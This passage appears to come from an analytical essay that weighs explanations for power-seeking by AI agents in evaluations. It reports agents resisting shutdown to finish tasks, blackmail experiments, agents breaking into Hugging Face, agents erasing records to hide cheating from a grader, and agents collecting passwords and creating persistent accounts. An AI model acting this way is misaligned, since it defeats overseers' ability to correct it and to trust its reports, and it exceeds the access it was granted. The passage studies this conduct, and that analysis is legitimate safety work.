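The habit explanation may also account for the different results from OLMo-3 and OpenAI's models. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that training a model by checking its answers to maths and coding problems gives it little direct reason to acquire resources or preserve itself. In OpenAI's training, breaking out of bounds sometimes earned reward. Both results fit the view that training encourages power-seeking mainly where power-seeking earns reward, though they aren't directly comparable because one measures written answers and the other measures actions.

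Unclear instructions explain the shutdown tests well and part of what happened at Anthropic and AISI. Anthropic's agents had good reason at first to think that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. This explanation is much weaker for the agents that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that they sometimes tried to erase or alter records to hide their cheating from the automatic grader, and that they said so explicitly in their written reasoning. They seem to have understood that the grader would reject what they were doing.

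Unclear instructions alone don't explain why an agent would put its task ahead of shutdown, since an instruction that doesn't say which takes priority could just as easily lead the agent to stop too soon. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always tried to protect its work instead, which suggests that it gave finishing the task a lot of weight by default.

The idea that models were imitating stories is most plausible for the blackmail experiments, where the situation resembled a story. Amodei worries that models might copy stories of AI rebellion. A threat to terminate the AI is a standard part of such stories, but it did not increase power-seeking in the system administration tests. In a routine setting, then, the threat alone doesn't seem to be enough to make models imitate these stories.

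Agents may also imitate people. Models have learned about computer security partly from descriptions of human intruders, who routinely collect passwords and create lasting accounts in case they need them later. OpenAI's agents may have done the same because break-ins usually include these steps, whether or not each one helped with the task. If so, a forecaster who considered only what the task required would underestimate how much access the agents would take.
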